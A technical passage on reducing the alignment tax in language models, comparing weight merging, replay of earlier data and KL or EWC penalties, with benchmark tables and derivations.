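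| Llama 3 8B | Before DPO | 57.7 | 7.97 | 22.92 |
| | After DPO | 58.0 | 8.04 | 24.10 |
| | Merged once | 56.8 | 8.15 | 24.12 |
| | Merged at every step | 59.3 | 8.23 | 25.67 |

The table only partly supports Lu and colleagues' conclusion that a single merge reduces the alignment tax but lowers reward. DPO had not lowered the benchmark average of any of the three models, so there was no drop in the average for merging to reverse. Scores in some categories had fallen, and merging raised several of them. For example, the smaller Qwen model's score on agent tasks fell from 70.8 to 67.5 after DPO and rose to 70.5 after merging. But the merged 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored lower than both of its parents on both preference tests, and the merged Llama model scored lower than both of its parents on the benchmark average. Some of these differences are small enough to be noise, but a developer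 still can't assume that a merged model will score between its parents.

Merging at every step works differently from interpolation. Let Δ be the update that an ordinary optimizer would make at a given step, and τ the SFT model's weights minus the pretrained model's. The most successful version, OnDARE, updates the weights by

(1 − w)R(Δ) + wR(τ)

R keeps a random selection of the entries and sets the rest to zero, and w is a very small coefficient. Lu and colleagues first tried merging the full weights at each step, but training was unstable. In the version they adopted, the second term pushes the model further in the direction that SFT had already moved it, rather than pulling it back to the SFT checkpoint.

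OnDARE beat ordinary DPO on all three measures for all three models, which no other method in the comparison did. It's less clear how much of this comes from merging, because the best benchmark average was at w = 5 × 10⁻⁷, where a thousand steps add at most 0.05% of τ. Dropping updates at random may account for part of the benefit. A baseline that drops updates without adding τ raised the benchmark average by 0.3 points on the smallest model and 0.2 on Llama, compared with 0.5 and 1.3 for OnDARE. Most of OnDARE's gain on Llama came from one category, which tests whether the model mixes languages unexpectedly. Over the other six categories, the average gain was about half a point.

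Lu and colleagues also varied how often they merged, from every 5 steps to every 200. Less frequent merging lowered MT-Bench scores considerably and the benchmark average by less, so frequent merging seems to matter more for alignment gain than for preventing forgetting. With KTO in place of DPO, the method improved both measures, but with IPO it raised MT-Bench and lowered the benchmark average from 58.1 to 57.0. The method requires keeping τ in memory, and it can't be combined with LoRA unless SFT used LoRA as well.

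### When merging damages the model

Harmon and colleagues tested merging in October 2025 as part of their study of released models and concluded that it does not reliably reduce forgetting. They merged three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, giving the earlier checkpoint a weight of 20% or 80%. In two of the pairs, the earlier checkpoint was Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and the later one was a reasoning model, either OpenThinker or OpenThinker3. The table shows the percentage of MMLU questions that each mixture could answer, corrected for guessing. The figures come from the ceilings printed in the paper's appendix.

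| Share of the earlier checkpoint | OpenThinker: mathematics | OpenThinker: liberal arts | OpenThinker3: mathematics | OpenThinker3: liberal arts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 65 | 73 | 65 | 74 |
| 80% | 70 | 73 | 27 | 39 |
| 20% | 63 | 67 | 13 | 30 |
| 0% | 72 | 59 | 81 | 69 |

With OpenThinker, the 80% mixture kept most of the gain in mathematics and lost nothing in liberal arts. With OpenThinker3, both mixtures were far worse than either parent. They often repeated words or phrases and never gave a final answer.

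The OpenThinker result is better than the paper's conclusion suggests, because the paper's main comparison uses the later checkpoint as the reference. That comparison measures how much merging undoes the new training, which is closer to intransigence than to forgetting. Measured from the earlier checkpoint, OpenThinker lost 15.8% of the liberal arts questions, while the mixtures with 20% and 80% of the earlier checkpoint lost 9.4% and 3.7%. Merging therefore reduced forgetting in this pair, but in the OpenThinker3 pair it roughly tripled forgetting, from 9.8% to between 29% and 35%.

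The paper describes the third pair as the Qwen 2.5 base model and its code-specialized version, but the printed ceilings almost exactly match those of the code model and its instruction-tuned version, so the merge may have been between those two. Straight-line mixtures scored between 53% and 56%, close to the two reference models' 54% and 58%. Spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the checkpoints, scored between 44% and 50%.

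Harmon and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. One is that they merged only two checkpoints, whereas earlier work often merged eight or more. This can't be the main reason, since Lin and colleagues' merges and the successful OpenThinker merge also used only two.

The other suggestion, that their checkpoints were unusually far apart, is more plausible because a longer path is more likely to cross a region of high loss. It could also explain why OpenThinker3 failed when OpenThinker didn't, although both started from the same model and learned to reason. But the paper doesn't report the distances. OpenThinker3 forgot less than OpenThinker before merging, so if it did move further, forgetting little wouldn't be a sign that a model is safe to merge.

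A third possibility is the type of training. Lin and colleagues merged models from before and after preference training, while Harmon and colleagues' pairs involved reasoning or code. None of those pairs isolates the effect of preference or safety training, so the two papers don't contradict each other. Reasoning training alone doesn't prevent merging, as OpenThinker shows. Harmon and colleagues also cite a 2025 project that merged a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model with a model adapted to a particular language. Both came from the same Llama model, and the merge preserved both abilities. Preference training doesn't guarantee success either, since single merges after DPO gave weak results.

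Distance is the best candidate of the three, but training type and distance vary together in these studies. An experiment could separate their effects by saving checkpoints throughout a single preference-training run, merging each with the starting model, and checking whether the mixtures begin to fail as the distance grows. Repeating this with reasoning data would show whether failure starts at a similar distance. A developer who only wants to know whether a particular pair can be merged can start by testing the halfway point, which takes little compute.

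### Measuring the exchange rate along the path

Interpolation is also useful to someone who never intends to release a merged model. Each ratio gives a pair of scores, and the differences between neighboring pairs show how much capability the model loses for each additional point of alignment. Suppose a developer tests five ratios and gets these invented results, measured from the checkpoint before alignment:

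| α (share of the aligned model) | Alignment gain | Alignment tax | Extra tax per extra point of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 0.25 | 12 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 25 | 7 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 28 | 13 | 2.00 |

Dividing the final tax by the final gain gives an average loss of 0.46 points of capability per point of alignment. The rate rises along the path, from 0.08 at the start to 2.00 at the end. A developer who values the two kinds of point equally should stop at α = 0.75, because beyond it each point of alignment gained means losing more than a point of capability. One who values capability twice as much as alignment should stop at α = 0.50. Merging also preserves more capability than splitting prompts between the two models. At a gain of 20, merging loses 3 points, while splitting would lose 9.3.

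The rate can even be negative. HMA raised both the win rate and the capability scores of the Zephyr models, so the last part of the move from the SFT model to the DPO model appears to have reduced capability without improving alignment. One would expect this if training had continued past the point where the true reward levels off, which might not have been visible in the training reward.

Noise affects these rates more than it affects the scores, because each rate is a ratio of two small differences. In the example, a random error of 1 point in each capability score could hide the first step's tax, so rates measured over wider steps are more reliable.

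The rates also describe only one path between two particular checkpoints. A different training method might achieve the same gain with less loss, so a high rate on this path doesn't prove that alignment has to cause that much loss. And if the scores don't change smoothly, no single exchange rate can describe the path. In the OpenThinker merges, for example, the mathematics score rose from 65 to 70, fell to 63 and then rose to 72 as the later model's share increased.

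## Experiments with replay of earlier data

Weight interpolation reduces the alignment tax after training, whereas replay does so during training. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, replay beat interpolation only on reading comprehension. Replay had better results in other experiments, which suggest that the loss function applied to the replayed text matters as well as the text.

### Pretraining text in InstructGPT's training

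Ouyang and colleagues trained two versions of their PPO models, and the ones they call InstructGPT come from the version with replay, PPO-ptx. It maximizes

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

The first average is the usual PPO objective, the reward minus a penalty on drift from the SFT model, with β = 0.02. In the second average, z is a random passage from GPT-3's pretraining data. Pretraining maximized this log-probability, so including it continues pretraining alongside reinforcement learning. The coefficient γ on the second average was 27.8, and it is zero in plain PPO. OpenAI used eight pretraining passages for each of 256,000 training episodes, or about two million in total.

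The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. The last column is the share of PPO's loss, relative to GPT-3, that replay repaired.

| Benchmark | Worked examples in prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx | Loss repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | no | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 | 15% |
| DROP | yes | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 74% |
| SQuADv2 | no | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 | 78% |
| SQuADv2 | yes | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 | all |
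| French to English | no | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 | 69% |
| French to English | yes | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 | 76% |
| HellaSwag | no | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 | all |
| HellaSwag | yes | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | all |

Replay recovered most of the lost performance on every test except DROP without worked examples. SFT had already lowered the score on that test to 15.8, so replay during reinforcement learning only brought it back to roughly that level.

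Labelers liked PPO and PPO-ptx about equally, but replay undid part of the improvement in truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, the share of answers that were both true and informative was 75.2% for the largest model without replay (PPO) and 68.9% with it (PPO-ptx). For the smallest models, the shares were 52.4% and 28.5%, compared with 19.3% for GPT-3 at that size. Some loss is to be expected if the pretraining text repeats the misconceptions in the test, because replay brings back what the old data taught, including things that alignment was meant to change.

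Replay also didn't prevent forgetting indefinitely. When the team trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, its DROP and SQuADv2 scores started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

### Replay compared with a stronger KL penalty

Raising β, the weight on the KL penalty, would have been a simpler remedy than replay. Ouyang and colleagues tried this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with γ, the weight on the pretraining loss, set to zero and the penalty measured from GPT-3. Even at β = 2.0, 100 times the usual value, scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and the reward fell considerably. With the usual β and γ at 20 or more, both scores recovered with little loss of reward.

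Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, report a similar result for reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. While training a 0.76-billion-parameter model, they mixed in text like that used in its midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that uses curated data. This text made up at most 5% of the training tokens. Mathematics accuracy barely changed, and the model became better at predicting unseen midtraining text, whereas it became worse under the usual sequence of separate stages. None of the KL penalties they tried did as well, and the strongest one greatly reduced mathematics accuracy. However, accuracy on programming tests fell as the share of replayed text rose.

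Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the pretraining data is critical for keeping the old abilities. That is probably right, but their comparison changed both the text and the loss function. The KL penalty applied to responses to customers' prompts, and the replay term applied to pretraining text. A penalty on those responses doesn't directly constrain what the model does with pretraining text. Separating the two factors requires testing a KL penalty on the replayed text.

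### Two losses for the same replayed text

Marek and colleagues made that comparison in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They trained on

L = L_new + λ L_replay

where L_new is the next-token loss on the new task and λ sets the strength of replay. For L_replay they compared two losses. Let p₀ be the next-token probabilities of a frozen copy of the original model and p those of the model in training. At each position in the replayed text, the losses are

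next-token loss = −log p(the token in the text)

KL loss = Σ p₀(v) log( p₀(v) / p(v) ), summing over every token v in the vocabulary

Suppose that after "the sky was", the original model gives "blue" a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%, and the next word in the replayed text is "grey". The next-token loss keeps falling as the probability of "grey" approaches 100%, while the KL loss is lowest when the model keeps the original 60% and 40%.

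If the original model generated the replayed text, "grey" will appear 40% of the time, and the two losses have the same gradient on average. The next-token loss is noisier because its target is the single sampled word. If the text comes from another source, the gradients differ even on average. The next-token loss trains the model to predict that source's text, while the KL loss still trains it to match the original model's predictions.

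The team first pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of web text and then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. KL replay caused the least forgetting, and it worked as well with the model's own samples as with real pretraining text. Next-token replay was only slightly worse. LoRA learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more.

### Samples from an empty prompt

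A developer who lacks the pretraining data can let the model generate a substitute. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens every text in pretraining, and the model then wrote text resembling its pretraining data. Its first three samples were the title of a randomized trial, an essay on the history of Cinderella and some Python code. With this method, the developer doesn't need a set of prompts. It seems difficult to generate prompts with a chat model, because its later training usually teaches it only to answer them, and any list that a developer chose would cover only part of what the model knows.

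They then fine-tuned this model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. They measured learning by next-token accuracy on unseen examples, and forgetting by average accuracy on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge. The original Llama data isn't public, so they compared the model's own samples with pretraining data from OLMo 3.

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average score on the three tests, and KL replay prevented nearly all of the drop with either source of text. Next-token replay of the OLMo data caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that the model was in effect learning a second new dataset. This is a risk for developers who replay a public corpus in place of the original, since the standard method uses next-token loss.

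All three tests measure knowledge and reasoning with multiple-choice questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether Llama still followed instructions or refused dangerous requests. Replaying samples that look like web pages may do little to preserve either behavior. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) examines instruction following with IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The company trained the chat model Qwen3-8B on internal documents and, as replay data, mixed in the model's own answers to a broad set of chat prompts.

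| Model | Questions on the documents (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
| Trained on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat replay | 36 | 79 |
| The same, then distilled from Qwen3-8B | 41 | 83 |

Replay prevented most of the loss, but it also lowered the score on the new material by 7 points. No mixture preserved the original IFEval score, and neither did training on chat samples alone. In a separate test, Qwen3-32B got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate when trained only on its own samples. Thinking Machines attributes this to noise. Any finite batch of samples differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so training on it changes the model, and the old samples then no longer match what the model would generate.

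The last row of the table shows the result of training with a loss closer to KL replay. The trained model wrote new answers to the chat prompts, and the original model's probabilities served as the target for each token. This recovered another 4 points without any loss of knowledge. In both sets of experiments, a model's own samples helped, and the original model's probabilities preserved more than the sampled words did. But next-token replay of a model's own samples prevented forgetting almost completely in only one of them. The models, learning rates and tests all differ, so the reason isn't clear.

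### The capacity limit

Marek and colleagues also found a case in which replay can't prevent forgetting. They pretrained two 6-million-parameter models on English, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000 (about 100 billion tokens in total), and then fine-tuned both on Spanish with KL replay. The first model learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but every improvement in the second model's Spanish made its English worse.

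They attribute this to a model's limited storage capacity. They cite estimates of two to four bits per parameter, which gives a model of this size between 1.5 and 3 megabytes. A model that has used nearly all of its capacity has to overwrite something to learn anything new. Raising λ doesn't solve this. With strong replay, the small or heavily trained models often failed to reach the target Spanish loss within 100 passes over the data, so they showed intransigence instead of forgetting.

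Two further comparisons support the explanation. Models with longer pretraining forgot more than others of the same size, and larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. In a similar experiment with mathematics data, however, adding replay reduced forgetting much more than increasing model size did. The team inferred spare capacity from model size and pretraining loss rather than measuring it directly, so some other effect of long pretraining could have contributed to the forgetting.

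Most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters, and only the Verilog one used a model with a billion. All of them trained models on a new language or subject by next-token prediction, and none used preference training. They are therefore only indirect evidence about the alignment tax, but they support some explanations of it more than others.

Lack of capacity is an unlikely cause of the alignment tax in large models. GPT-3's training compute implies about 300 billion tokens of pretraining, or fewer than two per parameter, so it should have had capacity to spare. Its reading and translation scores still fell, and replay reversed most of the drop, as one would expect if the main problem was that nothing in the training objective protected those abilities. Lack of capacity is a more plausible cause in small models. Marek and colleagues note that some developers now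 train these on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run. A small model that loses capability after alignment may not have had room for both its earlier abilities and the new behavior. A developer could test this by giving a larger model from the same family the same training.

Preference training also differs from these experiments in that it often requires the model to answer familiar questions differently, whereas a model can learn Verilog without changing what it writes about Cinderella. When the replayed text covers those questions, the replay loss works directly against alignment, and spare capacity won't help. The fall in TruthfulQA scores with PPO-ptx may be an example.

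### Replay in a production pipeline

*LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026), a survey, lists replay among the most common methods in practical systems that keep training a model on new data. Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, describes a recent example in unusual detail. The British company Locai Labs started from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, an aligned model with 120 billion parameters, and trained it to use a computer terminal, speak Welsh and know British customs. It made one pass over nine datasets with LoRA. Three of the nine were replay:

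- 8,200 of Nemotron's own responses to chat and instruction-following prompts
- 2,060 of its reasoning traces
- 15,000 instruction-following conversations from its original training data

Together they made up 22% of the examples in the datasets but slightly less than 10% of the tokens, because the terminal sessions were so long.

| Test | Nemotron 3 Super | Jupiter-N |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2 (terminal tasks) | 43.6 | 52.7 |
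| Welsh MMLU-Lite | 56.0 | 61.3 |
| IFEval, reasoning off | 79.9 | 81.0 |
| IFEval, reasoning on | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| IFBench (harder instructions), reasoning on | 69.7 | 73.8 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 93.6 | 94.0 |
| AgentHarm, reasoning on (harmful tasks completed, lower is better) | 55.4 | 53.8 |

Jupiter-N improved at what it was trained to do without a measured loss elsewhere. Drayson credits replay for this, but he didn't train a version of the large model without it. LoRA with a low learning rate might have caused little forgetting even without replay.

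The evidence on replay comes from pilot runs on a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model and is mixed. Without replay of the model's own responses, IFEval fell from 88.7% to 86.1% and the GSM8K mathematics score fell from 85.8% to 81.7%. With replay, IFEval fell only to 88.2%, but GSM8K fell to 81.1%. Drayson also changed other training settings between these runs and warns against treating them as a controlled experiment. Still, the pattern is plausible because the replayed prompts were mainly chat and instructions.

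### What to replay

The pilot runs suggest that replay protects abilities close to the replayed data, so a developer who knows which abilities are at risk can choose replay data close to them. However, replaying data on the same subject isn't always enough. When Song and colleagues removed the programming sources from their replay mix, accuracy on programming tests went up, as long as they replayed at a constant rate. Stopping replay halfway through training also improved programming accuracy, though the model then lost some of its improvement on midtraining text.

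The answers matter as well as the prompts. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained chat models on the eight TRACE datasets in sequence. They compared replay of the original answers with replay of the model's own answers, keeping those that scored highest on each task's metric. The results are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Replay | Size of replay set | Backward transfer | Final accuracy (%) |
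|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −13.93 | 55.02 |
| Original answers | 1% | −4.27 | 62.57 |
| Own answers, best | 1% | −2.29 | 65.45 |
| Original answers | 10% | −1.37 | 66.08 |
| Own answers, best | 10% | −0.65 | 65.92 |
| Own answers, worst | 10% | −3.47 | 65.01 |

Even a very small amount of replay removed most of the forgetting. The model's own answers helped most when the replay set was small. At 10% replay, they still halved the forgetting, but final accuracy was no higher, which means the model had initially learned the tasks slightly less well. Replaying its worst answers caused more forgetting than replaying the original ones, presumably because this reinforced the model's mistakes. Self-generated replay for alignment therefore needs a quality check, at least where answers can be wrong.

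Access to the original data also makes forgetting easier to measure. *Replay on Demand* (2026) tested replay during continued pretraining, using a Nemotron model's own corpus for that model and the same corpus as a substitute for Qwen3.5's private data. Replay reduced forgetting on tests of ability in both cases. But for Qwen, the loss on replayed text was a weaker guide to what the model had kept, because Qwen hadn't originally learned from that text.

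### What replay costs

PPO-ptx took twice as long to train as PPO. With four pretraining passages per episode instead of eight, the loss on pretraining text often rose during training. With 32, human ratings were better in early tests, but training took several times as long. Reinforcement learning still used far less compute than pretraining. Marek and colleagues limited the compute spent on replay by using replay batches a quarter of the size of the new-task batches. The KL loss also requires computing the frozen model's probabilities, and self-generated data has to be sampled first.

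Replay can offset some of the compute it adds by allowing faster training. In the English and Spanish experiments, replay kept forgetting low even at a high learning rate, so the model reached the same Spanish loss in less time. Ouyang and colleagues similarly noticed that PPO became less sensitive to the learning rate when they mixed in pretraining data.

### When replay data resembles the test

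Replay data that resembles the benchmark can make retention look better than it is. Three tests could have shown that Jupiter-N forgot general abilities. Two of them, IFEval and IFBench, measure instruction following, and most of the replayed examples were instruction-following or chat data. The rise on IFBench is probably new learning, and it doesn't show whether the model kept abilities that the replay data left out. Song and colleagues measured retention partly by the loss on unseen text of the same kind as the replayed text. That loss fell below its starting value, so it reflects further learning as well as retention.

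Chen, Zhu and colleagues used the same metrics to choose which answers to replay and to score the finished model. They also tested a version that chose answers by the model's confidence instead. Its backward transfer was −2.08 at the 1% size, slightly better than the main version's, so the shared metrics don't explain their result.

One way to separate retention from new learning is to train another copy of the model on the replay data alone. Suppose a model scores 60 on a test before alignment, 52 after alignment without replay and 60 after alignment with replay. The alignment tax with replay appears to be zero. But if the copy trained only on replay data scores 66, alignment still lowers the score by 6 points relative to training on that data alone. The comparison with the original score is the right one for deciding whether to release the model, while the comparison with the copy is better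 for judging whether replay prevented forgetting.

Developers can also test abilities that the replay data doesn't cover. Nemotron 3 Super officially supports six languages besides English, and a model that has just learned Welsh could easily have lost some ability in them. The published results for Jupiter-N don't include tests in any of these languages.

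## Penalties for moving away from the original model

KL replay is one of several methods that penalize changes in a model's weights or outputs. Nearly all the output penalties, and one of the weight penalties, have to be computed on a dataset. For alignment, the choice of dataset can matter as much as the formula.

### Penalties on the weights

Let dᵢ be the change in weight i since the original model, and L_new the loss on the new task. The simplest penalties treat every weight alike:

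L1: L_new + λ Σ |dᵢ|

L2: L_new + (λ/2) Σ dᵢ²

The L1 penalty pulls each weight back equally hard however far it has moved, so a weight doesn't move unless the new task's gradient on it is larger than λ. The L2 pull, λdᵢ, is negligible at first and grows with distance, so L2 allows small changes everywhere and discourages large ones. Neither penalty needs data from earlier training.

*A Deafening Silence* (2026) tests an L2 penalty on a Qwen model trained on 40 million tokens of Korean text. The penalty removed 64.3% of the forgetting and 15.4% of the learning. According to the paper, the learning was lost because L2 also limits changes to weights that the new task needs.

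Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, gives each weight its own penalty:

L_new + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ dᵢ²

Fᵢ = average of ( ∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θᵢ )²

Here x is an input from the old task and y is an output. Fᵢ, the Fisher information of weight i, is large if a small change in the weight would greatly change the probability of y, so the penalty for moving such a weight is also large. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) describes the procedure for a language model and estimates Fᵢ from squared gradients over 100 batches of pretraining-type text. It leaves Fᵢ unscaled, so its values of λ run from 1,000 to 40,000. Values of λ from different papers therefore can't be compared directly.

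On small image benchmarks, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, found that EWC forgot much less than training without a penalty but learned new tasks slightly less efficiently. Chaudhry and colleagues point out that gradients are close to zero once a network has fitted the old task, so Fᵢ may be too small to protect anything. This should matter less for language models because the next word is rarely certain, so single examples still give large gradients even when the average gradient is near zero.

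### Penalties on the outputs

Users see a model's outputs, not its weights. In *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past*, Pan, Swaroop and colleagues (2020) argue that keeping weights close doesn't ensure that predictions stay close, so it is better to constrain the predictions directly. They add that this takes more computation, and that earlier methods that did this had not consistently beaten weight penalties.

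Distillation trains the new model to match the original one's output probabilities. *When Synthetic Data Hurts* (2026) gives the penalty from an early method, Learning without Forgetting, as

T² KL(p₀ ‖ p)

p₀ and p are the output distributions of the frozen original and the model in training. The temperature T flattens both, so that unlikely options count for more, and T² keeps the gradients at a similar size. As *Continual-learning for Modelling Low-Resource Languages from Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the method needs no old data. It compares the two models on the new task's inputs.

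RLHF computes its KL penalty, β KL(π ‖ π_ref), on responses from the current model π, while distillation computes its penalty on responses from the original model π_ref. Suppose the original model gives two good answers equally often and the new one gives only the first. The divergence in the RLHF penalty, called reverse KL, is then log 2, or about 0.69. The divergence used in distillation, called forward KL, is infinite because the new model never gives an answer that the original often gave. Forward KL therefore looks better for preserving old abilities.

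According to *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025), developers almost always use the SFT model as the reference for the penalty. A penalty with that reference can't restore anything that SFT already lost, such as most of InstructGPT's missing points on DROP.

DPO has no separate penalty, but its loss comes from the RLHF objective of reward minus KL penalty. For a given prompt, the best possible model under this objective is

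π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The standard model of preferences says that people prefer response y_w to y_l with probability σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). Z(x) is the same for both responses and cancels. As *AlphaPO* (2025) sets out, substituting the rewards leaves the DPO loss:

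−log σ(βm), with m = log( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) )

*Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) gives each pair's weight in the gradient as σ(−βm), which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin m grows. With β = 0.1, the weight falls to 0.1 when m reaches about 22. With β = 1, it does so at about 2.2. A larger β therefore makes each pair's weight shrink faster as the margin grows, but nothing in the loss pulls the model's other predictions back toward those of the original model. If both responses became 100 times less likely, m and the loss would be unchanged.

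### Why EWC approximates a KL penalty

Weight and output penalties are more closely related than they look. Let d be a small change in the weights θ₀, and let E be the average over outputs that the original model would give. Expanding the log-probability to second order gives

KL(p₀ ‖ p) ≈ −dᵀE[∇log p₀] − ½ dᵀE[∇²log p₀] d

The first term is zero, because E[∇log p₀] is the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, and that sum is always 1. Differentiating once more shows that −E[∇²log p₀] equals E[∇log p₀ (∇log p₀)ᵀ], the Fisher information matrix F. Therefore

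KL(p₀ ‖ p) ≈ ½ dᵀF d ≈ ½ Σ Fᵢ dᵢ²

Reverse KL has the same approximation. The last step keeps only the diagonal of F, since the full matrix for a billion weights would have 10^18 entries. Multiplying the result by λ gives the EWC penalty. In practice, researchers usually compute Fᵢ from the answers in a dataset instead of the model's own outputs, which is a further approximation.

For example, a model with two weights, a and b, might answer "yes" with probability σ(4a + 0.2b). Both weights start at zero, so the probability starts at 50%. The Fisher information is then 0.25 × 4² = 4 for a and 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01 for b.

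| Change | L2 penalty (λ = 1) | EWC penalty (λ = 1) | Exact KL(p₀ ‖ p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a by 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.0199 |
| b by 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| a by 0.1 and b by −2 | 2.005 | 0.04 | 0 |
| a by 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.33 |

The first two moves are the same size, but the first changes the model's predictions 400 times as much, measured by KL. L2 penalizes them equally, while EWC's penalty matches the KL for both. In the third row, the two weight changes cancel, so the model behaves exactly as before. EWC still penalizes the move because it leaves out interactions between weights. In the last row, the step is too large for EWC's approximation to be accurate. Reverse KL would be only 0.60 there, so the two directions of KL are no longer close either.

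### Which data the penalty uses

Suppose that b in the example also controls how well the model writes code. If the developer computes Fisher information only on the yes-or-no prompts, the value for b will be close to zero, and EWC will add almost no penalty for changing it. A KL penalty on those prompts also doesn't measure changes in the code the model writes. This is a particular problem for alignment because alignment prompts are mostly chat and harmful requests, whereas the abilities at risk include translation and mathematics.

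The clearest evidence comes from translation training. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a million Spanish and English examples. They then tested it on eight general benchmarks and checked whether it followed instructions about a translation's formality, grammatical gender and length.

| Method | Data used for the penalty | Translation quality | General tests | Translation instructions |
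|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 86.0 | 66.8 | 71.1 |
| No penalty | – | 87.0 | 55.8 | 32.3 |
| KL penalty | translation training data | 86.9 | 57.8 | 32.1 |
| EWC | 10,000 general instructions | 87.0 | 65.1 | 35.3 |
| EWC | 1,600 translation instructions | 87.0 | 58.1 | 34.8 |
| EWC | 800 general and 1,600 translation instructions | 87.0 | 63.3 | 35.0 |

EWC with general data reduced the drop on general tests from 11.0 points to 1.7 without lowering translation quality. When EWC used only translation instructions, the drop was 8.7 points. Adding just 800 general examples removed most of the difference, so the kind of data mattered more than the amount.

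The KL penalty barely helped, which Scholz and colleagues attribute to computing it on the translation data, where the model has to change anyway. A stronger penalty on the new task's data might not have solved the problem. In the Korean experiment, a KL penalty removed about 96% of the forgetting but also at least 95% of the learning, so it was little better than not training. KL replay in *Forgetting in Language Models* avoided this by using text that resembled the old data.

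However, EWC failed to protect the model's ability to follow translation instructions even when Scholz and colleagues estimated Fisher information on examples of those instructions. They think translation training keeps changing the weights behind this ability and a fixed penalty can't prevent that, but they didn't measure how far individual weights moved, so this is still a hypothesis. If it is right, the hardest abilities to protect during safety training will be those closest to refusal, such as answering harmless questions that sound dangerous. Mixing control examples and some general data into training kept the translation-instruction score at 67.0, but only when the control examples used the test's own prompt wording. With different wording, the score fell to 33.7.

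Other results for EWC are less encouraging. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports a test on new facts that used facts the model already knew in place of the unavailable pretraining data. At the best setting, accuracy was 0.948 on the new facts and 0.826 on a held-out set measuring older knowledge. A much stronger penalty raised accuracy on older knowledge to 0.869 but cut accuracy on the new facts to 0.444. EWC did no better than would be expected of plain L2, and LoRA gave similar results. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning outside language models, reports that EWC improved a PPO agent's backward transfer from −0.904 but left it negative.

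Few published studies test whether EWC protects general abilities during preference or safety training. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) instead uses EWC to keep a model safe during later fine-tuning. That problem is easier in one respect, because the developer who did the safety training has the data needed to estimate Fisher information.

### KL penalties in preference training

KL penalties have been tested more directly. In Lin and colleagues' RLHF comparison, weight interpolation had a better trade-off than the penalties they tried, but *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the form of the penalty matters a great deal. In its experiment, three Qwen3 models were trained first on mathematics and then on chat, with a reward model scoring the chat responses.

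Each pair of numbers in the table gives mathematics retained, then chat improvement. The pair is 100 and 0 for the model before chat training, and 0 and 100 for a model trained on chat without a penalty.

| Penalty | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 68 / 85 | 26 / 102 | −340 / 78 |
| Forward KL | 71 / 93 | 73 / 98 | 45 / 102 |
| Forward KL among correct answers only (CoKL) | 72 / 101 | 75 / 101 | 46 / 104 |

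Forward KL retained more mathematical ability than reverse KL at every model size, with a small advantage for the smallest model and a large one for the other two. With reverse KL, the largest model lost more than four times as much mathematical ability as it did with no penalty. The scale divides by the loss without a penalty, so it may exaggerate the difference if that loss was small. The model also improved less at chat, so this looks more like a training failure than an unfavorable trade-off.

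CoKL, the paper's own method, preserves the relative probabilities of different correct answers but leaves the model free to answer correctly more often. The argument for it is that an ordinary KL penalty limits how much a model can improve. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the original model is right with probability q, the best achievable probability under reverse KL is

σ( log( q/(1 − q) ) + 1/β )

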